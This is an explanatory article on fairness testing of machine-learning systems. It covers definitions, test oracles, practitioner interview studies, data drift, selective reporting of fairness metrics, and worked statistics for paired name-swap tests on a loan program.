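# How companies test AI systems for fairness

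## What fairness testing is and what practitioners say they test

Fairness testing means running software to find out whether it treats people or groups worse because of characteristics such as gender, race or age. Companies apply it mostly to machine-learning systems, which derive their decision rules from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such systems help decide who gets a loan or a job, and some American courts use them to estimate who will reoffend. If the past decisions in the data were unfair, the learned rules can be unfair too, even if nobody intended harm.

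*Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers on the subject, traces interest in fairness to the late 1960s, when psychometricians (who design and study exams and psychological tests) began to investigate whether educational tests were fair. Machine-learning and software researchers began studying fairness around 2008, and 89% of the publications on fairness testing date from 2019 or later.

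A 2016 case at Amazon shows why a company might want to test its software for fairness. Amazon used software to choose where in the United States to offer free same-day delivery. The software left out minority neighbourhoods, often ones where every surrounding neighbourhood got the service, although it did not explicitly consider race. Amazon reversed course within days under public pressure. In *Fairness Testing*, an early formal treatment of the subject, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) argue that Amazon would surely have preferred to find the problem itself before release.

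### The basic terms, with a loan program as the example

Galhotra and colleagues explain their ideas with an imaginary bank program. It takes an applicant's name, age, race, income, savings, employment status and requested loan amount, and outputs either "give loan" or "do not give loan".

Age and race are *sensitive attributes*, meaning personal characteristics that should not cause worse treatment. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) contrasts race and gender in loan approval with credit score and annual income, which it treats as legitimate because they are relevant to the task. The distinction is less clear when legitimate attributes correlate with sensitive ones. If older applicants have higher incomes and larger savings on average, a program that uses only income and savings will still lend to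 a larger share of older people than of younger ones.

Lenders treat ordinary inputs with some suspicion. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how American financial institutions test for discrimination. A regulator told them that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Green variables have a clear and defensible relationship to credit, yellow ones need further analysis, and red ones are not allowed in a model.

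Chen and colleagues define a *fairness bug* as any imperfection in a software system that causes a mismatch between the required fairness conditions and the actual ones. If the bank requires that approval rates for women and men differ by at most 5 percentage points, a program that approves 40% of men and 30% of women has a fairness bug. If the bank had set no requirement, the same 10-point gap might still be troubling, but it would not be a fairness bug under this definition.

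Chen and colleagues also define fairness testing narrowly, as activities that reveal fairness bugs by executing code. Under this definition, inspecting the training data by eye or mathematically proving a property of the program is not fairness testing, however useful it may be. Practitioners use the term more loosely, which makes some of their statements hard to interpret.

A *test oracle* is the rule that decides whether a program's output passes or fails. For most software, testers can apply the oracle to one input at a time. For example, a sales-tax calculator given a price of $100 and a tax rate of 8% should return $8, and any other answer is a failure. But testers can't tell from a single rejected loan application whether the rejection was unfair, because that depends on how the program treats other people.

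Fairness tests commonly make one of two comparisons. *Individual fairness* requires that similar applicants receive similar decisions, so the test compares one person with another. *Group fairness* requires that the system treat demographic groups similarly, so the test compares summary figures, such as the percentages of women and men who get a loan.

Galhotra and colleagues propose a strict and convenient test for individual fairness. The tester runs the same loan application twice, changing only the applicant's race, and checks whether the decision changes. Nobody has to know whether the applicant deserved the loan, because the test oracle is whether the two decisions match.

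The two kinds of oracle test different meanings of "fair", so they can disagree about the same program. Galhotra and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that approves a random 30% of applicants from one race and the 30% with the most savings from the other. A group oracle passes this program because the approval rates match, even though it applies different rules to the two races. The program that reads only income and savings always gives the same answer to two applications that differ only in age, but its approval rates for old and young applicants may differ widely.

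Software designed to be fair still needs such tests. Galhotra and colleagues ran their method on 20 software systems, 12 of them from earlier work that aimed to avoid discrimination. Techniques for removing discrimination failed in many situations, and the software discriminated against up to 98% of one subset of possible inputs.

### Eight steps from the research literature

An oracle is only one piece of a longer procedure. de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, condense the workflow of Chen and colleagues into eight steps. For the loan program they might look like this:

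1. State the fairness conditions. The bank decides, say, that a change of race must never change the answer, and that approval rates for women and men may differ by at most 5 points.
2. Create the oracles. Each condition becomes a check that a computer can carry out: an equality test for the pairs, a subtraction and a threshold for the groups.
3. Obtain test inputs, either by sampling real applications or by generating artificial ones.
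4. Run the inputs through the program and record every violation.
5. Assess whether the tests were adequate. If only three of 500 test applicants are over 70, a clean result is weak evidence about people over 70.
6. Write bug reports that allow a colleague to reproduce and locate each problem.
7. Repair the software, then test again.
8. Monitor the program after release, using the new applications that come in.

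This is ordinary software testing with fairness conditions added, but researchers have studied some of the steps more than others. Chen and colleagues found that the literature deals mainly with generating test inputs and identifying oracles, and they list the other activities as open challenges. They knew of no work that tested machine-learning libraries, or the parts of a product that do not learn, such as data storage and user interfaces, for fairness bugs. In *Software Fairness*, Soremekun, Papadakis and Cordy (2025) reviewed 164 publications and reported that the first step, specifying fairness requirements, is under-studied. A company that wanted to follow all eight steps would find little research to guide it on some of them.

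The first step is hard because fairness requirements can be imprecise. Boufaied and colleagues quote a sample requirement from the literature that a loan system must ensure applicants are "treated fairly regardless of their financial background". They call it imprecise, and read literally it is also strange, because a lender has to look at an applicant's finances. Somebody must decide which parts of a financial background are evidence of ability to repay before testers can turn the requirement into an oracle.

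American financial institutions have worked under anti-discrimination law for nearly 50 years, so lending should be the industry most likely to have a settled version of the eight steps. Black and colleagues found a required procedure at every regulated firm their participants described. Many firms first rate a model by risk, and models that directly affect consumers, such as those that approve or price loans, get the most thorough testing. Staff review the model's inputs, then compare outcomes between groups. If a disparity is a problem by the firm's own measures, many firms look for an alternative model that performs about as well with a smaller disparity.

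Firms differ, however, in the oracle they use to decide whether a model passes. Some compare outcomes across groups directly and judge whether the disparity is large enough to matter. A lawyer at another institution described comparing the model's predictions with each group's historical default rate, and treating the model as low-risk if it did not make the existing disparity worse. A model that faithfully reproduces a historical difference in default rates between Black and white borrowers could fail the first check and pass the second. An engineer added that firms tested mostly for race and sex, although the law protects several other characteristics.

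### Interviews at one South American software company

Lending is unusual in having regulators who inspect the work. De Souza Santos and colleagues studied how ordinary software teams test AI systems for fairness at a single company. The company is a South American software firm, founded in 1996, with 1,200 employees and clients in the Americas, Europe and Asia.

The participants worked on four projects. One translates sign language into Portuguese text in real time. Another builds predictive models and digital twins (software replicas of physical equipment) for the petroleum and energy sector. A third uses large language models in education, and the fourth does facial recognition. None of them screens loan or job applicants. It is unclear whom a biased model would hurt in the energy project, and confidentiality agreements restrict the details that might clarify this. Two of the four systems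 have to recognise human hands or faces, which probably explains why so many of the quotations are about skin, bodies and light.

The researchers interviewed 22 people in three rounds between June 1 and July 5, 2024. They began with software testers, but widened the sample after learning that data scientists were evaluating models and datasets, programmers were writing small tests of their own, and designers were checking interfaces for bias. The final sample included nine data scientists and only four testers, along with four designers, three programmers, a researcher and a manager.

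Each interview lasted 15 to 25 minutes, and the guide had six main questions. Interviewers used the last one to ask for a step-by-step description of how the project tests for fairness or bias, which left little time for the answer. If a participant left out one of the eight steps, the team may have skipped it, or the participant may not have had time to mention it.

The researchers used GPT-4 Omni, a language model from OpenAI, for the first pass through the transcripts. They instructed it to extract every passage about what people test, how they test it, what they leave untested and what gets in the way. They reviewed its codes by hand and compared a random 20% of the extracted quotations with the original transcripts. Pairs of researchers then grouped the codes into broader categories without the model. Comparing quotations with the transcripts is a good way to catch invented or garbled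 ones, but it is less likely to catch omissions, because the sample includes only passages the model extracted.

### What the participants tested

The researchers sorted the answers into three targets. The first, which they call *diversity and inclusivity*, is closest to the textbook idea of fairness testing. One participant described bringing in people of different skin tones and watching how the algorithm responded to each of them. Another used examples of people with reduced mobility. Both run a system on inputs that vary in a sensitive attribute, so they are tests in the full sense. The oracle is less clear, because the first participant's published quotation does not include what response would have counted as a failure.

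Other statements under the same heading describe data collection. One participant said the team looks for people of different ethnicities, races and genders to build a more diverse dataset, and another said the team tried to assemble a database that reflects Brazil's ethnic diversity. Collecting data is not a test by Chen and colleagues' definition, because no program runs and nothing can fail, though it is sensible and may well prevent unfairness.

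The next target, *model consistency*, is whether a model behaves reliably on unfamiliar or unexpected inputs. One participant checked whether the model gave good results on new data. Another started with exploratory tests, experimenting with the system and looking at its answers. Any competent team would run these tests whether or not it cared about fairness. A loan program can be perfectly consistent and still turn down women at twice the rate of men. Consistency becomes relevant to fairness when someone measures it separately for different groups, and the quotations do not show whether anyone did.

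Like the company, a practitioner interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues blurred fairness and general quality. Using a covid-19 dataset as an example, the practitioner said that the model is fair if its accuracy is greater than 80%. But a model can reach 80% accuracy overall with 90% for one group and 50% for another, if the second group is small enough.

The remaining target is *data representation and balancing*. Participants checked whether the training data contained enough of everything, and one said the team had tested how balancing the data affected the model's results. Another checked whether "the classes are well distributed" and called this critical to avoiding bias. It is unclear from the quotation whether "classes" meant demographic groups, which would make this a fairness check, or the categories that the model predicts, which is the usual meaning in machine learning. Balancing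 those categories doesn't ensure that demographic groups are well represented. For example, a loan dataset can contain equal numbers of people who "repaid" and "defaulted" but hardly any women.

De Souza Santos and colleagues describe diversity and inclusivity as the most socially driven target and the other two as more technical. Arguably, the two technical ones are fairness tests only if somebody breaks the results down by group.

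The researchers identify four mostly improvised strategies the teams use to test: repeatedly testing and adjusting, manipulating and simulating data, computing metrics, and using specific tools such as generative models.

### The changes in data that participants left untested

Several participants in the study also admitted that they had not thoroughly examined how their models behave when the incoming data change drastically. One gave "large lighting variations" as an example. Another said their team does not examine extreme changes, such as concept drift, "in all cases", which suggests that it does in some. Two more raised similar concerns.

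Drift is a change over time in the data that a deployed system receives, or in how those data relate to the right answer. A recession can cause both changes for a loan program, since more applicants report they have lost their jobs and a given income may no longer predict repayment as well as it did.

This can become a fairness problem even if nobody changes the program. Suppose it approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in each of two groups. If half of each group would repay, it approves 50% of each group. Then a large factory closes in a district where most residents belong to one of the groups, and the share of that group who would repay falls to 30%. With the same error rates as before, the program now approves 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% of that group, 12 percentage points less than the other.

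*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves the general pattern. When only the frequency of the true outcomes changes within each group, a requirement of equal error rates carries over exactly from training to deployment, while some other fairness conditions can drift even though the classifier stays fixed. In the loan example, a bank that required equal error rates would still pass its test after the factory closed, but a bank that required similar approval rates would have a new fairness bug, which it would find only if it kept testing.

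*KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, reports that most of the literature on audits evaluates a model at one fixed point in time, and that later shifts can worsen fairness while overall performance seems stable. A team that tracks only overall accuracy could miss this. *KAISEN* applies a statistical alarm, which detects shifts in a tracked figure, to fairness gaps between patient groups, but presents this as an initial probe and not as a validated monitoring tool.

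There is also some evidence from credit scoring. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tracked fairness gaps across several test years while holding the model's architecture constant. The gap between racial groups in the rate of positive predictions ranged from about 1 to 3 percentage points. Among people whose true outcome was positive, the gap ranged from about 1 to 8 points. The gaps moved most in 2020 and 2021, when the data included simulated recession conditions. Because the gaps are modest and the recession was partly artificial, a bank can't use the result to estimate how much drift to expect, but it suggests that a fairness measurement from one year is not a reliable guide to the next.

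Part of the problem is in the definitions. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) points out that individual and group fairness both assume a fixed distribution of data, while companies often train a model on one population and use it on another. The eight-step procedure addresses this by monitoring the model after release. The admissions about drift cast the most doubt on this step, but they are only indirect evidence because they concern what the teams tested, not what they monitor.

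### How far the interviews can be trusted

The study's most obvious limit is that all its participants work for one company. De Souza Santos and colleagues describe their findings as transferable to similar settings, but do not claim that they generalise statistically.

The study also relies mainly on what people said about their own work. The researchers compared the interviews with test plans and internal documents, but the participants chose and supplied these. The study doesn't report that the researchers watched anyone run a test, and the published evidence consists of quotations, without test results. When a participant says that the team tested a model with different skin tones, readers learn that this kind of test exists at the company, but not how many people took part, what the team measured or whether the model passed.

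*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) is inconsistent about its number of participants. The paper gives 22, and its demographic table adds up to 22, but most of the percentages in the text fit a total of 25. For example, it reports the eight participants who were women or non-binary as 32%, which is 8 out of 25, whereas 8 out of 22 would be 36%. The percentages for the two participants with disabilities (8%) and the five who identified as LGBTQIA+ (20%) also imply a total of 25. The abstract on the conference page gives the number of practitioners as 25.

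An earlier short paper, *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, de Lima and colleagues, 2024), apparently draws on the same fieldwork. It reports the same dates, the same four projects and 22 professionals. But its interviews lasted 23 to 42 minutes, three participants answered a written questionnaire because they could not take part in recorded interviews, and its demographic table is slightly different. Perhaps those three account for the difference between 22 and 25, though neither paper confirms this. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the quotations, but they are a good reason not to use the quotations to estimate how common any practice is.

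The study is fairly typical of the field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of how companies try to build AI responsibly. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 papers, with an average of 27 participants. Only three papers reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, so the lack of direct observation is a weakness of almost the whole literature. The South American setting is less common, since around 80% of the papers included participants from the United States.

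Two other interview studies covered more than one company. In one, Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, for 26 to 60 minutes each, about AI projects in 23 countries. They left the word "fairness" out of their invitations to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about it. The interviewers explained the concept to participants who did not know it, which may have influenced some of the later answers.

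For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and researchers at seven companies that each serve more than a billion customers a year. The interviewees build recommender systems, the programs that choose which products, posts or videos a user sees. The interviews lasted 45 minutes to an hour and took place over three weeks in 2022. The study did not include anyone from the legal, data or fairness teams the interviewees work with.

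## Repeated testing and adjustment with user feedback

De Souza Santos and colleagues found that one strategy at the South American company is to test a model, change something and test it again. One participant said the team "did continuous iteration tests" and used the results to adjust the model in real time. Others described many rounds of adjustment in response to users' feedback, and one mentioned "several iterations with the customer".

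A round of testing for the loan program might start with a tester suggesting a scenario, such as retired applicants with small pensions and large savings. A data scientist runs a few hundred such applications and finds that the program rejects most of them. Pensioners have also been complaining to the bank. The data scientist adds more retired borrowers to the training data, retrains the model and runs the same applications again. If the approval rate looks better, the team goes on to another scenario.

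Data scientists lead these cycles at the company, while testers mostly help by defining scenarios. De Souza Santos and colleagues think this narrows the view of fairness, because people trained to test have little input into decisions about testing. It probably also means the person who adjusts the model often judges whether the adjustment worked. The published quotations don't show how many rounds a team runs or what result would end the cycle.

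### Three phases at large technology companies

Yan and colleagues interviewed people who build recommender systems and found that fairness work at their companies has three phases, which run alongside the ordinary work of building the system.

The *prototyping phase* begins while engineers are still gathering data. The legal team tells them which features, such as sensitive attributes, they may not use. The engineers then guess where the training data might be unfair and write metrics to check their guesses. For example, an engineer might suspect that the old system seldom showed videos by new creators, and count how often those videos appeared. Participants generally started from metrics they had used in earlier projects rather than from academic research, and one called these initial metrics "intuition-based".

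In the *internal phase*, before release, engineers check whether the metrics work and search by hand for unexpected results. They repeat this several times, hoping to find as many problems as possible before users do. One participant said this takes careful looking and "is not fun".

The *collaborative phase* begins when real users start using the system. This is usually when the company's fairness team first sees the project and comments on it, although most engineers can decide whether to act on the comments. One engineer said their team would normally remove a feature if asked to, but a request involving a lot of work would need a broader discussion. Engineers also look through the new user data for kinds of unfairness they hadn't anticipated, and write metrics for those too.

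By the end of a typical project, participants had written more than five new metrics. Some of this is unavoidable, since nobody can write a metric for a problem they haven't thought of yet. But half of the participants also had trouble reusing colleagues' metrics, because they could find the old code but not the documents explaining what it was for. As a result, two systems at the same company may have to meet different standards of fairness simply because different people built them.

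Companies rely on live users because recommender systems are hard to test on old data. A bank can test a loan program on old applications, at least for the people it lent money to, because it knows whether they repaid. A recommender system's old data only record how people reacted to what the previous version showed them, so if the new version would show someone different videos, there is no record of how they would react. The engineers must either build a model of how users will behave, which one participant called "really hard", or release the system and watch, in which case real users are the first to encounter an unfair version.

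### Testing many versions on the same people

Most teams measure a model on a held-out test set, which is data they keep out of training. This works well the first time. But if a team uses the result to decide what to change, and then tests the new version on the same data, it begins to select versions that happen to suit the people in that test set.

Suppose a team has 20 equally good versions of the loan program. Each has a true *recall* of 0.80 for women, meaning it would approve 80% of all qualified women. The test set contains 100 qualified women, so the standard error of each measurement is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04, and about two-thirds of the versions will score between 0.76 and 0.84. If the scores are independent, the highest of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high, at about 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.04 = 0.875. The team chooses that version, and on fresh data its measured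 recall falls back to about 0.80, even though nobody cheated or miscalculated.

In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because versions of one program are similar and are tested on the same 100 women, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. The inflation is also much smaller for larger groups. With 10,000 qualified women, the best of the 20 versions would score only about 0.807. Since minorities often make up a small part of a test set, repeated testing is likely to distort their results more than the overall accuracy.

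Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) produced a similar illusion with mortgage data from Boston in *D-Hacking*, short for "discrimination hacking", which can be deliberate or accidental. They trained four types of model, using software meant to reduce the gap between women and men in the rate of positive predictions. They repeated this ten times, each time randomly splitting the data into a training part and a test part. Logistic regression, a simple and common type of model, did worst, with an average gap of 20.08 percentage points, compared with 9 to 11 for the others. But on its best split, its gap was 6.74 points, smaller than any other model's on the same split. A team that looked only at that split would pick the type of model that was least fair on average, believing it was the fairest.

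Averaging results over several splits of the data and reporting confidence intervals would have exposed the problem. Neither takes much extra work, because most teams already do both when they measure accuracy. Fresh test data are a more thorough remedy but can be very hard to collect. If a minority makes up 5% of a bank's applicants and 40% of its members qualify, the bank needs 5,000 new applications to find 100 qualified members. It must then wait to see who repays, and it will never learn whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

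The fresh data also have to come from the population the model will be used on. In another experiment, Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested models on mortgages from urban Boston, then tried them on a more rural area nearby. The model that was fairest in the city had a gap of 1.02 points in the city and 5.94 in the more rural area, where a different model was fairest. New test data from the city would not have revealed the larger gap.

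### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

A team can also get a flattering result from a single model by measuring it in many ways and reporting only the best result. Meding and Hagendorff (2023) demonstrated this in *Fairness Hacking* with a model that predicts how much medical care American patients will use. Of the 12 fairness metrics they computed for race, four indicated a bias against white people and eight indicated a bias against Black people. A team could therefore support either conclusion by choosing which metrics to report.

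Putman, Lewis and Rudoler, in *How is fairness measured in practice?*, call the selective reporting of favourable measures "fairness washing". They also found no consensus on which measures suit which situations. This makes fairness washing hard to prove, because almost any choice of measure is defensible when taken alone. An engineer who writes five new metrics during a project could do something similar without meaning to deceive, by being less convinced by the metrics that give bad results.

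The choice of groups to compare can affect the result of a fairness test, as can the choice of metric. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random characteristics and a program with no built-in bias. By chance, the program still appeared biased on some of the characteristics. The standard remedy is to widen the confidence intervals to account for the number of characteristics tested.

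Correcting for multiple tests can also be abused. In the medical data, recall differed between racial groups by 12.1 percentage points, and the uncorrected confidence interval, from 0.3 to 23.8 points, just excluded zero. After a correction for all 134 characteristics in the dataset, the interval included zero. The correction reduces false alarms, but a company that wants a clean result could test race alongside a hundred irrelevant characteristics so that the corrected gap looks like chance.

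Choosing the groups and metrics in advance, and writing down the reasons, prevents both kinds of selection. This is hard to do in the work that Yan and colleagues describe, where engineers discover problems halfway through and need new metrics for them. *D-Hacking* recommends a reasonable compromise, which is to record every analysis and report the exploratory ones separately from those that produce the final figures. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) propose multiverse analysis, in which a team evaluates many plausible combinations of design decisions instead of defending one.

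In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners struggled to keep documentation up to date while models changed quickly. Software can log each run automatically, but somebody still has to write down why the team changed the model or dropped a metric.

### Feedback from the people who stay

Users notice problems that testers did not anticipate, so their comments are valuable. But those comments are a much less reliable guide to which group has the worst problem.

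Complaint counts can mislead a company about which users its system fails most often, because groups differ in size and in how often they complain. For example, a face-unlock app might fail to recognise 5% of its 900 users with lighter skin and 30% of its 100 users with darker skin, which is 45 and 30 people. If a third of the 45 complain, the company receives 15 complaints from the larger group. If 27 of the 30 delete the app and only three complain, a team that works through complaints in order of frequency will fix the wrong problem first. Even if a third of the 30 had complained, the company would have 15 complaints against 10, which conceals that the failure rate is six times higher for users with darker skin.

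Some companies keep databases of the failures that users report, according to the review by Deng and colleagues. These databases help a team find new kinds of failure. To compare groups, the team also needs to know how many people in each group used the system without complaining and how many gave up on it.

Recommender systems also collect implicit feedback from what users do, such as scrolling quickly past a video. Yan and colleagues note that users give this feedback more consistently than they press a button to reject something, but that it is harder to interpret. People may scroll past a video because it bores them, or because they have a theory about how the system works and are trying to train it.

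The system also influences the feedback it receives. If it rarely shows products from small sellers, it collects few clicks on them, which can look like a lack of interest. One participant admitted that adjusting a model with its own users' data "risks bringing in some confirmatory bias", but said the approach works for now.

A company can reduce these distortions by checking results for a random sample of all its users and by contacting former users. This costs money and requires information about users' race, age or disability, which they may not want to give. When a software company works for a client, its customer may not be the person whose face or hands the system has to recognise.

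### Repairs that harm another group

Suppose the data scientist succeeds in retraining the program to approve more pensioners. The retraining has also changed the program's decisions about everyone else, but the team has tested it only on pensioners.

*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) measured how methods that improve fairness for one sensitive attribute affect fairness for others. Fairness for an attribute not being targeted got worse in 57.5% of cases on average across the methods, and in 88.3% with the worst method. A team that doesn't check the other attributes won't know whether this has happened. The damage was smaller when the two attributes had a more positive correlation.

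Language models have the same problem. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models from 2023 and 2024 to avoid gender bias, then tested them on nine sensitive attributes. The test uses multiple-choice questions, half of which don't give enough information to answer. In one, parents can choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is which of the two is a good teacher. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. Overall scores improved for most attributes. But on the questions without enough information, all three models became significantly worse on physical appearance, and scores also fell for sexual orientation and disability.

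In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried four techniques on ten models and also found that reducing one bias often increased another. Their test had 976 examples about race but only 78 about religion, so a change of a few points for religion may well be due to chance.

Software engineers catch this kind of accident with *regression tests*, which they rerun after every change to check that what used to work still works. A fairness regression test would run the same set of applications through the system after each change and check the results for every group, including groups the change wasn't meant to affect.

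Such tests have to stay the same for the results to be comparable, so a team gradually tunes its program to them, as happens with other reused data. They are good for detecting new damage but poor for estimating how fair the program is, so the team needs separate data for that. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a team compares 100 groups and each comparison has a 5% chance of raising an alarm by accident, it will get about five false alarms after every change. One engineer interviewed by Yan and colleagues spoke of having "thousands of groups to consider".

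### When to stop testing

Testing and adjusting can go on indefinitely, so a team that hasn't decided in advance what result is good enough stops when it reaches the deadline. One participant in the South American study said that pressure for rapid results had kept the team from investigating some bias issues in depth. All the engineers in Yan and colleagues' study spent at most 10% of their time on fairness.

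Setting the threshold in advance is an improvement, but a program that should fail can still pass if the team may test as often as it likes. Suppose the bank requires that recall for women and men differ by at most 5 percentage points. True recall is 0.87 for men, which the bank knows precisely, and 0.80 for women, so the program should fail. But in a test of 100 qualified women, measured recall will be 0.82 or more about 36% of the time, and the program will pass. If the team keeps making adjustments that have no effect and tests each one on 100 new women, it will need fewer than three attempts on average to get a pass. Using new data for each test doesn't prevent this, because the team stops at the first lucky result.

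The bank could limit the number of attempts or use a larger test. With 1,000 qualified women, the same program would pass only about 6% of the time.

A team can also use a threshold to decide when to leave a model alone. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a common repair that gives each group its own cutoff score. The repair helped in 9 of 14 cases where the gap in positive predictions was more than 20 percentage points. It made things worse in 3 of 4 cases where the gap was below 5 points, though four cases are too few to establish a rule. All five failures among the models with the larger gaps became successes when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the cutoffs on held-out data, so some of the apparent harm came from how it was measured.

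### Automatic checks before and after release

Many software companies run tests automatically whenever an engineer submits a change, and block the change if a test fails. Researchers have begun to propose doing the same for fairness. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) outlines a plan to turn written fairness requirements into rules and tests that run this way. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of such automated processes, describes proposals to require fairness checks and human approval only for higher-risk systems and use lighter checks for lower-risk ones.

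Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, built a working example for models that predict heart disease. Their software blocks a model if women and men differ by more than 5 percentage points in positive predictions or in error rates, and logs every check. The original model had a gap of 31 points in positive predictions and none in error rates. After they reweighted the training data, the gaps were 4 and 3 points, and the model passed.

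The main dataset has only 303 patients, and the check uses a fifth of them, about 60 people. If 20 of those are women, a single changed prediction moves the women's rate by 5 percentage points, the largest gap allowed. The software also starts retraining automatically when a model fails. If it tests each retrained model on the same 60 patients until one passes, a model may eventually pass by chance.

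The team has to keep measuring fairness after release. People who write about fairness for practitioners seem to agree. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) found 22 sources that discussed monitoring and only 7 that discussed testing. But the engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed were mainly concerned with whether the live system was running, and didn't consider unfairness as urgent.

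Narla proposes an alarm that adds up the amount by which the gap between groups exceeds 11 percentage points at each measurement, and goes off when the total exceeds 10 points. With weekly measurements, a gap that stays at 13 points adds 2 points a week and sets off the alarm in the sixth week, while a sudden gap of 22 points sets it off at once. Narla tested this only on a simulated change. A company that used it would need to know which group each of its live users belongs to and have someone with time to investigate when the alarm goes off.

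## Altering existing data and generating synthetic data

Teams that lack data about a group of people often alter the data they have or generate artificial data. De Souza Santos and colleagues found both practices at the South American company and describe them as ways to broaden the inputs for tests. But some participants were trying to repair a model rather than test it. One said the team manipulated images "to mitigate bias", and another created synthetic data "to extend the training set".

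Synthetic images can legitimately be used to train a model or to test it, but the same images can't serve both purposes. If a sign-language model trains on 1,000 generated pictures of dark-skinned hands, brightly lit in front of a plain wall, it will probably do well when tested on those pictures but may still fail for a real user in a dim kitchen. Generating another 1,000 pictures for the test avoids exact duplicates, but the new pictures will have the same lighting and background. The final test needs real photographs, or at least pictures from a source that wasn't used in training. The published quotations don't show whether the teams kept training and test images apart.

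### Changing shirts, hands and names

Manipulation changes one feature of a real example and leaves the rest unchanged. A participant in the South American study described changing people's shirts, positions and characteristics of their hands, probably for the sign-language project.

Changing the colour of a signer's shirt in a recording tests whether a sign-language model relies on clothing, which shouldn't affect its output. If everyone who recorded a certain sign wore a blue shirt, the model may have learned to associate blue with that sign, and changing the colour will expose this. Such an association isn't a fairness bug in itself, though clothing can correlate with gender or religion. Changing the skin tone of a hand tests a sensitive attribute directly.

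Altering existing data for training takes little work because the correct label usually stays the same. If a team edits a photograph of someone signing "house" to make the signer's shirt red, the sign still means "house", so nobody has to label the new copy. But some edits change the correct label. In American Sign Language, the same hand shape means "mother" at the chin and "father" at the forehead, so a team that moves the hands in its images can end up with wrong labels.

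Altered copies also make a dataset look larger than it is. If a team photographs 20 people with darker skin and makes 50 versions of each photograph, it has 1,000 images but still only 20 people. Suppose the model recognises 80% of the images and gives the same result for every version of a person. The standard error is about 9 percentage points, but a team that treats the images as 1,000 separate people will calculate about 1 point and be far too confident in its result.

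To alter text, testers usually change names, pronouns or religions. Researchers have concentrated on tables of data such as loan applications, and Soremekun and colleagues found that software-engineering research on fairness has barely studied images, audio and text. Most of the South American projects, however, work with images or text.

### A paired test with 400 applications

In a *paired test*, testers run both versions of an example and compare the outputs. Suppose the bank copies 400 loan applications and changes only the name on each copy, from one common among white Americans to one common among Black Americans. The program gives both versions the same decision in 370 pairs. In 24 pairs it approves only the application with the white-sounding name, and in 6 it approves only the other.

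The *change rate* is 30 / 400 = 7.5%. If the bank's fairness condition is that a name must never change a decision, the program has failed 30 times, and each failure can go into a bug report.

The *net gap*, or the difference between the approval rates of the two sets of applications, is (24 − 6) / 400 = 4.5 percentage points.

*McNemar's test* checks whether chance could easily explain a split of 24 to 6. It ignores the 370 pairs with matching decisions. If names had no consistent effect, each of the 30 changed decisions would be equally likely to favour either name. The test statistic is (24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 10.8, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. By exact calculation, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 0.14% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the net gap runs from about 1.9 to 7.1 points.

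The bank should report both the change rate and the net gap. If the 30 changed decisions had split 15 to 15, the net gap and the test statistic would both be zero, although the name would have decided the outcome for 30 applicants. This could happen if the program favoured white-sounding names for large loans and Black-sounding names for small ones. Galhotra and colleagues object to group scores in general because opposite kinds of discrimination can cancel out.

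Language models complicate the test because they often give different answers to the same question. A team can measure this by sending the model identical copies first. If 6% of identical pairs receive different decisions, a change rate of 7.5% is unremarkable. The 24 to 6 split would still need an explanation, since random variation should favour both names about equally.

Free text also makes it harder to decide whether two outputs differ. Two polite refusals may be worded differently but be equivalent, and a single word such as "unfortunately" may matter. Galhotra and colleagues propose an *output distance function*, a rule for scoring how much two outputs differ, and note that writing one takes expertise in the subject. The tester then picks a score above which a difference counts as a failure.

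### Unrealistic pairs and hidden proxies

Changing one attribute can produce a record of a person who could not exist. If a tester changes an applicant's age from 60 to 25 but leaves 35 years of employment in place, the program's decision may change only because it handles impossible data badly. De Souza Santos and colleagues list such unrealistic tests and the false alarms they cause among the known difficulties of fairness testing.

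To deal with this, somebody should review all 400 pairs before anyone sees the decisions. Reviewing only the failures makes the result too favourable to the system. Suppose a reviewer reads the 30 changed decisions in the bank's test and discards 8 of the 24 against Black-sounding names because the name doesn't seem to fit the rest of the application. The split is now 16 to 6. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so evidence that was strong is now borderline. Yet there may be just as many odd pairs among the 370 that passed, which the reviewer never checked.

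Testers who keep only realistic inputs can also miss discrimination that matters later. Galhotra and colleagues point out that a program may discriminate on some applications that a bank's present customers never submit. The bank could reasonably ignore that discrimination until it enters a new market.

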